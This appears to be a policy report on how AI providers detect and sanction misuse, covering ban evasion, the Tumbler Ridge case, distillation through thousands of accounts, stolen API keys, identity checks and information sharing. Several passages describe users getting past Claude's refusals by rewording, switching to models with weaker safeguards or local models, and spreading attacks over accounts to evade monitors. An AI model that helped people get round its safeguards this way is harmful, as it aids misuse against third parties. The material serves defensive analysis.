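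This is probably because AI now does much of the technical work. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had the maximum score of 100, but used no more techniques than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it set up Claude to carry out a long series of steps with little human help.

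The strongest single warning sign was using Claude to move deeper into a network that the user had already broken into. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all 832. Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since this kind of activity probably raises the ratings for harm. Anthropic expects the sign to become less useful as more attackers do the same.

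A sample of banned accounts can't show whether a sign predicts misuse, because researchers also need to know how common the sign is among people who never misuse the service, and the sample includes none of them. The sample may also make skill look less important than it is. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor guide to who scores most, but tall people are far more likely to become professionals. Similarly, skilled programmers could be more likely than other people to attack computer systems, even if skill hardly distinguishes one banned attacker from another.

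### Trying again after a block

The chat filter on Roblox works somewhat like an AI model's refusal. It masks forbidden words before other players see them, and the sender can try again immediately. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users of four games in 2024 and 2025. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 of them (4.3%).

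A small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages. As on Reddit, this is probably partly because those users talk more. Kaushik and Hasan concluded that Roblox mostly judges each message by itself, which lets persistent offenders keep trying. But they could see only what appeared on screen, so they may have missed penalties Roblox imposed later.

The researchers also read 12,612 messages to see how 94 users responded to the filter. Some kept rewording a message after a block. But the researchers had chosen only people with at least seven masked messages, because they expected such users to be the most likely to try again. This excluded anyone who gave up after one block, so the study can't show what share of blocked users persist.

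People who retry a filtered message don't always have bad intent. One user reworded a message just to tell someone their name, which the filter had presumably hidden to protect children's privacy.

In the Roblox suspension trials, users with many earlier violations were much more likely to reoffend. How well a count of refusals would predict later misuse on an AI service depends on who gets refused.

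### Novelists, security testers and thieves

Many people who set off an AI service's filters mean no harm. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, about 62% were requests for help with writing, including fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that many story prompts are explicit and that others are hard to classify. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical and educational reasons. A crime novelist who asks about poisons for months may have a longer record than someone who asks once and intends to poison a person.

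Computer security is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone who tests a company's defences for a living may set off a filter every working day.

A user's record also depends on how strict the filters are at the time. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models, and that they can inconvenience harmless users. A user could therefore get a much worse record while asking the same questions as before.

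An account's record of misuse may reflect what somebody else did. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the misuse would have appeared under the company's account.

In other ways, a record of misuse on an AI service could be more informative than one on a forum. Forum users often misbehave because a thread is already hostile, but no other users are present in a private conversation with an AI model, so repeated misuse there probably depends more on what the person wants. A refusal also arrives immediately, so people who didn't know the rule can stop, and those who were only mildly curious have little reason to continue.

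People who keep trying after a refusal want the answer, but their persistence doesn't show why. A security engineer with a deadline may try as hard as a thief, particularly if the refusal was a mistake. Requests that involve a real victim, such as a stranger whose bank account is the target, are much stronger evidence of intent.

### How much a suspicious record proves

Suppose one user in 10,000 is dangerous, so a service with a million users has 100 dangerous ones. Suppose also that a record of, say, ten refused requests for malware in a month is 50 times as common among dangerous users as among everyone else. If half of the dangerous users have this record, so do 1% of the others.

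| | Dangerous users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| With the record | 50 | 9,999 |

Only 50 of the 10,049 people with the record, or about 0.5%, are dangerous, even though the record makes a user about 50 times as likely to be dangerous as the average user. This is the same base-rate problem as with predicting bans on CNN, but more extreme because dangerous users are much rarer. Among people already under investigation, perhaps one in 100 is dangerous, and the same record would raise that chance to 34%.

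A second sign that is also 50 times as common among dangerous users would raise the original 0.5% to 20%, but only if the two signs are independent. Repeated refusals usually aren't independent. A novelist whose thriller sets off the filter once will probably set it off again for the same reason, so the tenth refusal adds much less information than the first. A different kind of evidence, such as a file of stolen passwords, adds more than another refusal.

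A 0.5% chance that a user is dangerous can justify an extra automated check that delays a harmless user by a few seconds, but not a ban, which would shut out 9,999 harmless people to stop 50 dangerous ones. OpenAI chose a middle course for GPT-5.3-Codex by requiring people who often used its riskier cybersecurity abilities to verify their identity to keep them. Most professionals can do that, but criminals have good reason not to.

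### Judging the history instead of the request

Some detectors look for misuse in a user's whole history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls this a stateful defence. The system stores past requests and responses under a stable account, and blocks the user if together they point to misuse.

An account's history shows only part of the misuse if someone spreads it over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that combines evidence from many accounts. In simulated traffic, when both monitors wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, it caught 66% of coordinated attacks, while a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased, and a large AI service has far more harmless traffic than the simulation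 did. At a 1.47% error rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 14,700 false alarms daily.

A provider can also use a person's history to change how the model responds, without imposing a penalty. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its tests with several conversations per user, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm.

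Because OpenAI designed the test conversations to imitate dangerous situations, the results show that ChatGPT can use a warning sign, but not how often such a sign leads to real violence. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could affect several later conversations. In May 2026 the system covered only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI was considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra so that its behaviour can be adjusted for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

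Checking every user's full history in detail would be expensive. For Roblox, Kaushik and Hasan recommend a slower but more accurate check, possibly with human moderators, only for users who have had many messages blocked. An AI provider could do the same, as long as it cleared the novelists and security testers who turned out to be harmless.

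## Do warnings and bans stop people who misuse AI services?

Identifying a dangerous user does little good if the provider can't keep that person out. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over signs of possible violence, but she kept using it through a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software had detected the first account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral.

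Eight months later, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police. The company had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban for violent activity, but the system had missed her. O'Leary didn't explain why. She promised that OpenAI would improve the system and focus on the most dangerous offenders. She also wrote that under its newer rules, the company would have reported the first account to the police.

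OpenAI found the account once it had a name to search for, but this doesn't mean it could easily have found the account earlier. Searching for one known person is much simpler than comparing every new account with every banned one.

Victims and their families have since sued OpenAI. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that seven families filed lawsuits in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed more on September 2. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and wanted to alert the police, but were overruled. The September complaints blame the team responsible for public relations. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision or that the executive singled out in the complaints was involved. The April lawsuits also accuse the company of failing to act on the second account (Michigan Public,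 2026). OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the shooting.

The second account could show whether ChatGPT helped her after the ban, but in April its contents and dates were still secret. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to answer questions about it. More may soon become public. In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A coroner's inquest will also examine the role of AI, how she got the weapons, and whether public services failed, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

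### Would keeping her out have made a difference?

The case shows that a ban can close an account without keeping its owner out. According to Futurism, the plaintiffs in the lawsuits dispute that OpenAI "banned" her, because she quickly opened another account.

One case can't show how often banned users return unnoticed. Suppose 2,000 people banned for violent content open new accounts. If the provider's software recognises 95% of them, 100 get through. If it recognises 5%, 1,900 get through. A killer with an unnoticed second account could be among the 100 or the 1,900, so the case is compatible with both very good and very bad detection.

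It is also unclear whether an effective ban would have prevented the attack. Eight months is long enough to plan a shooting without a chatbot, or with another company's. If the records show that ChatGPT helped plan the attack after June 2025, an effective ban would at least have removed that help. If the second account contains little about violence, the ban might have made no difference. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans, but this is a professional judgement unsupported by figures.

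British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI, asserting that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That claim concerns OpenAI's decision not to contact the police rather than the ban. The police already knew the shooter. The authorities had dealt with her several times and had detained her more than once under mental health law (CP24, 2026, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*). A call from OpenAI would have given the police new information about her, but nobody knows what they would have done with it.

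The ban may even have made her harder to monitor. Any further violent conversation on her first account would have added to an existing record, but on an account that OpenAI hadn't linked to her, it would have looked like a first offence. Leaving a dangerous account open is also risky, because the provider goes on serving someone who may be planning an attack.

### Operators who come back

People who misuse AI for a living, or on behalf of a government, have more time and money to spend on returning after a ban. The clearest example is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

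In May 2026, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and escape the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available use AI models. Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

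The operator was back within days, even though this ban had taken far more effort than an ordinary one. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through other companies. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

In a case in Kenya, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then investigated and found an account writing political tweets in batches of 50, designed to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. The person may have turned to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have been using both all along.

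Most of the other case studies end with the ban, and Anthropic doesn't say, and may not know, whether the people involved came back. The report therefore provides good evidence that some organised groups return quickly, but it doesn't include a return rate.

### Thousands of accounts at once

Some operations don't need to come back after a ban because they have spare accounts ready. The largest ones in Anthropic's report used Claude for distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly doing it to Claude through accounts opened under false pretences. Its figures for five of them are below, where an exchange means one request and the model's response.

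| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

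The counts of accounts and exchanges don't always cover the same activity. For example, the account counts for Moonshot and Zhipu each come from a single ten-day period. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies.

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group. The ban removed thousands of accounts but didn't stop the copying.

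An offender may use many accounts for reasons other than evading bans. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, partly to get around usage limits. The operator's program produced 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time, and Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. That is about 100 batches, or three or four per account. A provider that closed all 29 accounts would report 29 bans for one offender.

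### When the account belongs to a victim

An access key is a code that identifies a customer's software to an AI provider. Anyone who steals the key can use the provider's model at the customer's expense, and any violations the thief commits go on the customer's record.

Anthropic describes an activist who, working alone, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in spring 2026 and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, a criminal broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its keys and switched to using them instead of their own. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. In both cases, the stolen keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself.

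Banning the account is a poor response when the misuse comes from a stolen key. It would shut out a company that had done nothing wrong, and perhaps all the users of its app, while the thief would lose one key and might have others. Cancelling only the stolen key would inconvenience the thief just as much and the customer far less, but the provider first has to realise that the key was stolen. That can take time, because the thief's requests arrive mixed with the customer's own.

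### What a warned user does next

On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. A similar effect would be harder to measure on an AI service. Anthropic's transparency figures on bans and appeals don't show what people did afterwards, and even a provider that tracked every warned account could misread the result.

Suppose a provider finds 2,000 users asking for malware and sends a warning to a randomly chosen half. Over the next three months, 500 of the unwarned users ask again, compared with 300 of the warned users, so misuse on the warned accounts is 40% lower. The provider can't tell from these numbers whether the warning led 200 people to give up or to take their requests to another provider, in which case it prevented no misuse overall.

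Checking whether warned users still make ordinary requests would help a little, since those who disappear altogether are more likely to have moved elsewhere. It wouldn't settle the question, because people can use separate accounts for ordinary work and misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a provider that looked at any one of them alone would have found no misuse.

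Anthropic's case studies show how some people reacted when Claude refused a request, which is a much milder response than a warning. Several reworded the request and tried again. The company behind an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated more innocent-sounding wording and kept building the same platform. After Claude refused to help a Chinese user with a report on suppressing unrest, the user asked again and got advice that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

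Refusals sometimes reduced the harm without ending the misuse. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist used anonymous sources instead. This may have spared those people, but the propaganda continued.

These reactions mostly come from determined people, because anyone who gave up after one refusal would have been much less likely to attract Anthropic's investigators. They are a good reason not to rely on refusals or warnings to stop organised groups, but they are weak evidence of how a student would react to a warning after asking how to hack a classmate's account.

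### What a banned user has to lose

A ban deters a purely calculating user when the chance of being banned, multiplied by what the user would lose, is greater than the benefit they expect from the misuse. Better detection raises the chance of a ban, but this does little to deter users who would lose almost nothing.

The loss from a ban, L, varies widely between AI users. Someone with a free account and no saved work loses a few minutes. A paid subscriber may lose months of projects and conversations, and a Google user could also lose an email account. A company whose product depends on the model could lose its business, so it has a strong reason to watch its own users. Someone using a stolen API key loses nothing of their own. Losing an account is also unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to die in an attack.

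By a rough calculation, bans can cost a large operation very little. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic, or fewer than 860 a day for each account. Assuming a replacement account costs $10, closing each account after one day would add a little over one cent to the cost of each exchange, and closing it after ten days would add about a tenth of a cent. Faster detection therefore makes bans more expensive for the offender, but a large company may still be happy to pay.

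Publicity could be a stronger deterrent for such companies. Even if it uses accounts opened under false names, Alibaba has a reputation to protect with its customers and business partners, who may read that Anthropic has accused it of fraud. Whether publicity has changed any company's behaviour is unknown.

### What a banned user can use instead

A ban limits what people can do only to the extent that they can't find a substitute. For someone banned from a forum, the substitute is usually a smaller site with fewer readers. Another provider's model may work equally well for someone who misuses AI, and they don't have to persuade an audience to follow them.

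Zhipu's employees seem to have compared providers in this way. Anthropic reports that they tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The operator of the life-science platform also rerouted biology requests to more permissive models. Stronger safeguards at one provider changed what both groups did, but part of the misuse moved elsewhere.

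Unauthorised services also pass on access to AI models. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access, 93% of them created in 2026.

Downloadable models limit bans even more, because they run on the user's own computers, where no provider can cut them off. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work, but acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the system. A Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences with Claude's help was also running a model on an internal network.

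The Malian case also shows that banning someone from an AI service does not remove the software, plans or articles the model has already produced, whereas a forum ban stops the abuse on that account. An AI provider's ban is therefore most useful early in a long project and almost useless against someone who needed only one answer and already has it.

The effect of a ban depends on how much worse the substitute is. One researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biology safeguards blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these helped mainly with clerical tasks and data analysis, and that a more capable model would have helped much more. The company is judging its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible. Losing access to the best model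 matters when a weaker one can't do the work, but a ban does little to stop people writing fake news or insulting tweets, because a weaker model is good enough for that.

Not everyone switches to a substitute, even a cheap one. When Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, only about 7% of its members appeared on the rival site Voat under the same name. Many people who misuse AI out of curiosity or boredom probably don't look for another service either. The people in Anthropic's case studies had more reason to look for one because they had projects to finish.

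### Who learns from a warning

People can learn the rules from a warning only if they didn't already know or understand them. Many of the people in Anthropic's report clearly understood them. A fake-news operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A Russian procurement manager had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get around European trade controls. Explaining a usage policy to these people would achieve nothing, and a specific warning could reveal which of their activities the company had noticed.

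But such people are probably a very small share of those who receive warnings from AI companies. In Meta's course survey, nearly half of Facebook users said they hadn't known the rule. AI rules are newer and often less intuitive. A novelist may not realise that a request looks like a plan for a real crime, and a security tester may not know that a provider expects professionals to apply for special access. A clear explanation could prevent many further violations by users like these. Warnings may therefore work on most people who receive them but do almost nothing to reduce the most serious misuse.

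Warnings can also help companies that build apps on an AI model, even when the companies have broken no rules themselves. A warning can alert them to a user they need to remove or a stolen API key.

### Losing an audience

A ban from an AI service rarely takes away someone's audience, which is much of the reason social network bans work on influencers. Even the propagandists in Anthropic's report had their audiences elsewhere. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles. Banning the agency stopped it from writing with Claude but left it with its websites and X accounts. Anthropic therefore shares its findings with social networks, which can remove the accounts that spread propaganda.

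One exception is a Chinese company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Cutting off Claude would have stopped their conversations, at least until the company connected another model.

### Cost, delay and information

Defenders of bans can accept most of this and still argue that bans are worthwhile, because a group that has to replace its accounts spends money and time it could have spent on its aims. It may also make mistakes while it rebuilds.

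How much a delay helps depends on how fast the misuse happens. Anthropic describes a hacker who went from a single stolen code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have come too late for that victim, though it might have protected the next one. Developing a weapon takes much longer. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group fired a rocket in a test that apparently failed, and within hours it asked Claude why. Losing access then could have set the group back considerably. But it had already built simulation software that worked without Claude, so the setback may have been smaller than Anthropic hoped.

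The delay can also be too short to matter. The operator of the life-science platform lost a few days, while scientific research takes months or years.

What providers learn in the course of banning accounts may do more good than the bans themselves. Before acting on the Malaysian operation, for instance, Anthropic had details it could use to map the rest of the network. When the life-science operator returned, its new activity helped investigators understand what they had seen the first time. OpenAI's tip about Kenya led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed.

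Most of this information comes from the investigation, however, and a ban can end the investigation. Once a group moves to a downloadable model, the provider can no longer see what it does. Banning accounts one at a time also gives a group the chance to adapt before it has lost much. Anthropic says it therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious accounts and then act against all of them together. This approach makes sense against a company copying a model over several months, but it is much riskier when a user may be about to hurt somebody, because the model might help them while the provider is still investigating.

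## Can a sanction follow the person instead of the account?

A person whose account is banned can often open another. To keep them out, the provider has to recognise their other accounts, find out who they are, or alert someone else, such as another company or the police. Providers already do all three to some extent, but they have published very little evidence of how well this works.

### Linking a person's accounts

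OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Closing accounts it already knows about is easier than stopping new ones. Roblox didn't close users' other known accounts in its suspension trials, which probably made the suspensions less effective.

Recognising a returning user's new account is harder, and OpenAI's system missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. O'Leary also promised that the company would regularly reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. That could help even when the system misses a returning user, because the software might flag what the person does on the new account.

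The number of banned accounts limits how widely a provider can use linking. Suppose its software compares each new account with every banned one and wrongly reports a match once in a million comparisons. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so an honest newcomer would match about 11 of them on average. If the list held only the 1,000 most dangerous users, about one honest newcomer in 1,000 would match anyone, and human reviewers could check those cases. O'Leary's promise to prioritise the highest-risk offenders therefore makes sense.

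Even then, some matches will be wrong. Two people who share a computer may look like one person, so a banned teenager's sister could lose her account too.

### Checking identity

An identity check makes it harder to return after a ban because most people can't easily get a second passport. It would remove the free new names that make cheating worthwhile in Friedman and Resnick's game.

Anthropic asks only some users for identification. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user needs an original government-issued photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can consult when necessary, for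 example to review an appeal.

Identity checks will keep a banned person out only if Anthropic asks for identification on the new account and compares it with the records of people it has banned. Anthropic says the checks help it enforce its rules, but it doesn't say whether it makes that comparison. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its safety and legal obligations.

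OpenAI has a stricter system for cybersecurity work, called Daybreak. Approved users get fewer refusals, and some get specialised models. OpenAI currently offers these levels:

| Level | Who can apply | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
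| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't set up the key can still use ChatGPT with ordinary access. The key also makes it harder for a thief to use a vetted person's account and leave violations on their record.

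Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use some models for legitimate work that safeguards would otherwise restrict. Anthropic says it has limited another model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners and, as of July 2026, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

With vetted access, a provider doesn't have to recognise every banned person. Someone who returns under a new name gets only ordinary access and has to pass the checks to get more. The restriction also covers people who have never broken a rule, so it can stop a first offence, which a ban can't. But it does nothing about misuse that needs only an ordinary model, such as writing fake news.

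Neither company has published misuse rates for vetted and unvetted users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A vetted professional can turn dishonest, and a criminal can get a job at an approved company. Even a low misuse rate among vetted users would be hard to interpret, because people who volunteer for an identity check are probably more law-abiding to begin with.

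### Telling other companies

A person banned by one company can move to another that knows nothing about them. The most developed attempt to deal with this is Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, for sharing information about child sexual exploitation between companies. A member that finds an offender can share "signals", such as account details, web addresses or hashes (digital fingerprints of images). Other members then check their own services.

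Lantern's rules require a person to review each signal before a company shares it. A company that receives a signal must investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules, so Lantern isn't a shared ban list.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports 31 members, including three financial institutions, and 983,602 signals shared during the year. Only 6,941 of these, or 0.7%, were account information. Almost all the others were web addresses and hashes, so Lantern mostly helps companies find abusive material rather than recognise people.

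Members reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of these signals, not counting action by the companies that sent them. The figure for 2024 was 102,082, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. This 69% fall doesn't show that Lantern became less effective, because companies report results voluntarily, are still changing how they count them, and shared less account information than in 2024.

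One Tech Coalition case study shows how a sanction can follow a person. Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. It shared the names of related accounts on Discord, a chat service. Roblox used the shared information to find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned for child exploitation, and Discord also banned accounts. But the Tech Coalition chose its case studies, so they don't show how often sharing succeeds.

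Lantern did little about AI services in 2025. Companies shared 5,641 AI-related signals, up from 327 in 2024, but all 5,641 came from social media companies. The most common type was links to services that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more AI companies in 2026.

AI providers have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025, its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share, and allows them to use the shared information to build profiles of attackers.

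The agreement deliberately covers only AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, and attempts to break into or manipulate AI models. A lone user planning a shooting doesn't seem to fit any of its categories, and the Forum doesn't mention sharing lists of banned users. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete security improvements, but gives no figures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announces plans to include other AI companies, which could help because a banned user may move to a smaller provider outside the group.

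Providers also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the political tweets in Kenya. Such tips help against organised groups, but they depend on an investigator who has time to look into the case and knows whom to tell.

### Calling the police

The police can do things that no provider can, such as visiting someone or seizing weapons. They can also act when the person has moved to another provider or to a model on their own computer.

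OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It has made its criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. After Tumbler Ridge, the company promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but published no earlier figure for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company also didn't break the number down. To judge the referrals, outsiders would need to know how many led the police to a real threat and how many attackers OpenAI failed to report.

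The more suspicions a provider reports, the more of them will be false. Suppose 500 million people use a service and 100 of them are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 200 people to the police, including 40 attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 70,000 people, including 70 attackers. The looser rule would find 30 more attackers, which could save many lives, but the police would have to investigate 69,800 more people. Only one referral in 1,000 would concern an attacker, compared with one in five under the strict rule. A mistaken police visit is also much more serious than a wrongful ban, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

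In the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw similarly called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". According to paNOW, a Canadian news site, she still wanted a narrow legal duty that protects users' privacy but requires companies to tell the police about serious threats.

Canada's government has proposed a weaker measure. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on June 10, would require operators of regulated chatbots to disclose the criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to notify the police. They would also have to tell a new regulator how many notifications they made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The bill wouldn't require operators to notify the police or to report what the police found. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by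 disclosing that it has none.

The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a human. The government could add further measures by regulation, possibly including a duty to notify the police. *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (iNFOnews.ca, 2026) reports that the bill was not yet law on November 19, when experts were urging MPs to pass it.

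Critics worry that companies will report too much even without an explicit duty to report. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, give companies a strong reason to be overcautious. The worry is reasonable, because a company faces lawsuits and terrible publicity if it fails to report a killer, but may face only a complaint if it reports a harmless novelist.

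### Europe's rule on repeat offenders

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and, if they continue, suspend them for a reasonable period. A platform must consider how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering both the number and the share is sensible, because some of the Reddit accounts that posted the most toxic comments were very busy ones whose comments were mostly harmless.

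The rule applies to the person using the service, not just to one account, but it doesn't specify how a platform should recognise someone who returns. Platforms must publish the number of suspensions, but they don't have to publish how many suspended people reoffend.

Article 23 doesn't cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, because it applies only to online platforms, which store users' material and make it available to the public. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Article 23 therefore covers Reddit and Roblox but not ChatGPT's search engine service, though ChatGPT must follow the Act's strictest rules for search engines by January 2027.

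Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who says ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Article 23 applies when someone repeatedly uses Grok to make illegal images and posts them on X, because X is a platform, but it probably doesn't apply if they make the images in a private chat and never publish them.

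Some of this may change. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT. Even a broader Article 23 would fit AI misuse poorly, because it punishes people for posting illegal content, while most people who misuse a chatbot are asking it for something.

### Mistakes that follow people

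A person banned by mistake can usually switch to another provider. If the sanction follows the person, they may lose that option. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people and sends their names to five competitors. If the competitors ban everyone on the list, the 1,000 wrongful bans lead to 5,000 more.

Lantern requires each company to find a violation on its own service before acting against an account. This largely prevents a wrongful ban from spreading to other services, because an innocent person's other accounts should contain no violations. It also means that an offender with a clean account elsewhere can keep it until they break a rule there. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that legal pressure could lead companies to act on signals automatically, which would remove the protection for innocent people.

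Corrections also have to reach every company that received the original signal. In 2025, Lantern members deleted 44,210 signals, including 453 with account information. Some were probably deleted only because their retention period had ended. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, so no one can tell from its records how many were mistakes.

Lantern's rules are stricter when the suspected offender is a child. Companies must do more to verify that sharing is justified, and they send the signal only to the company directly concerned. This is a sensible precaution because a mistake at 13 could otherwise affect someone for years.

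### Privacy, anonymity and research

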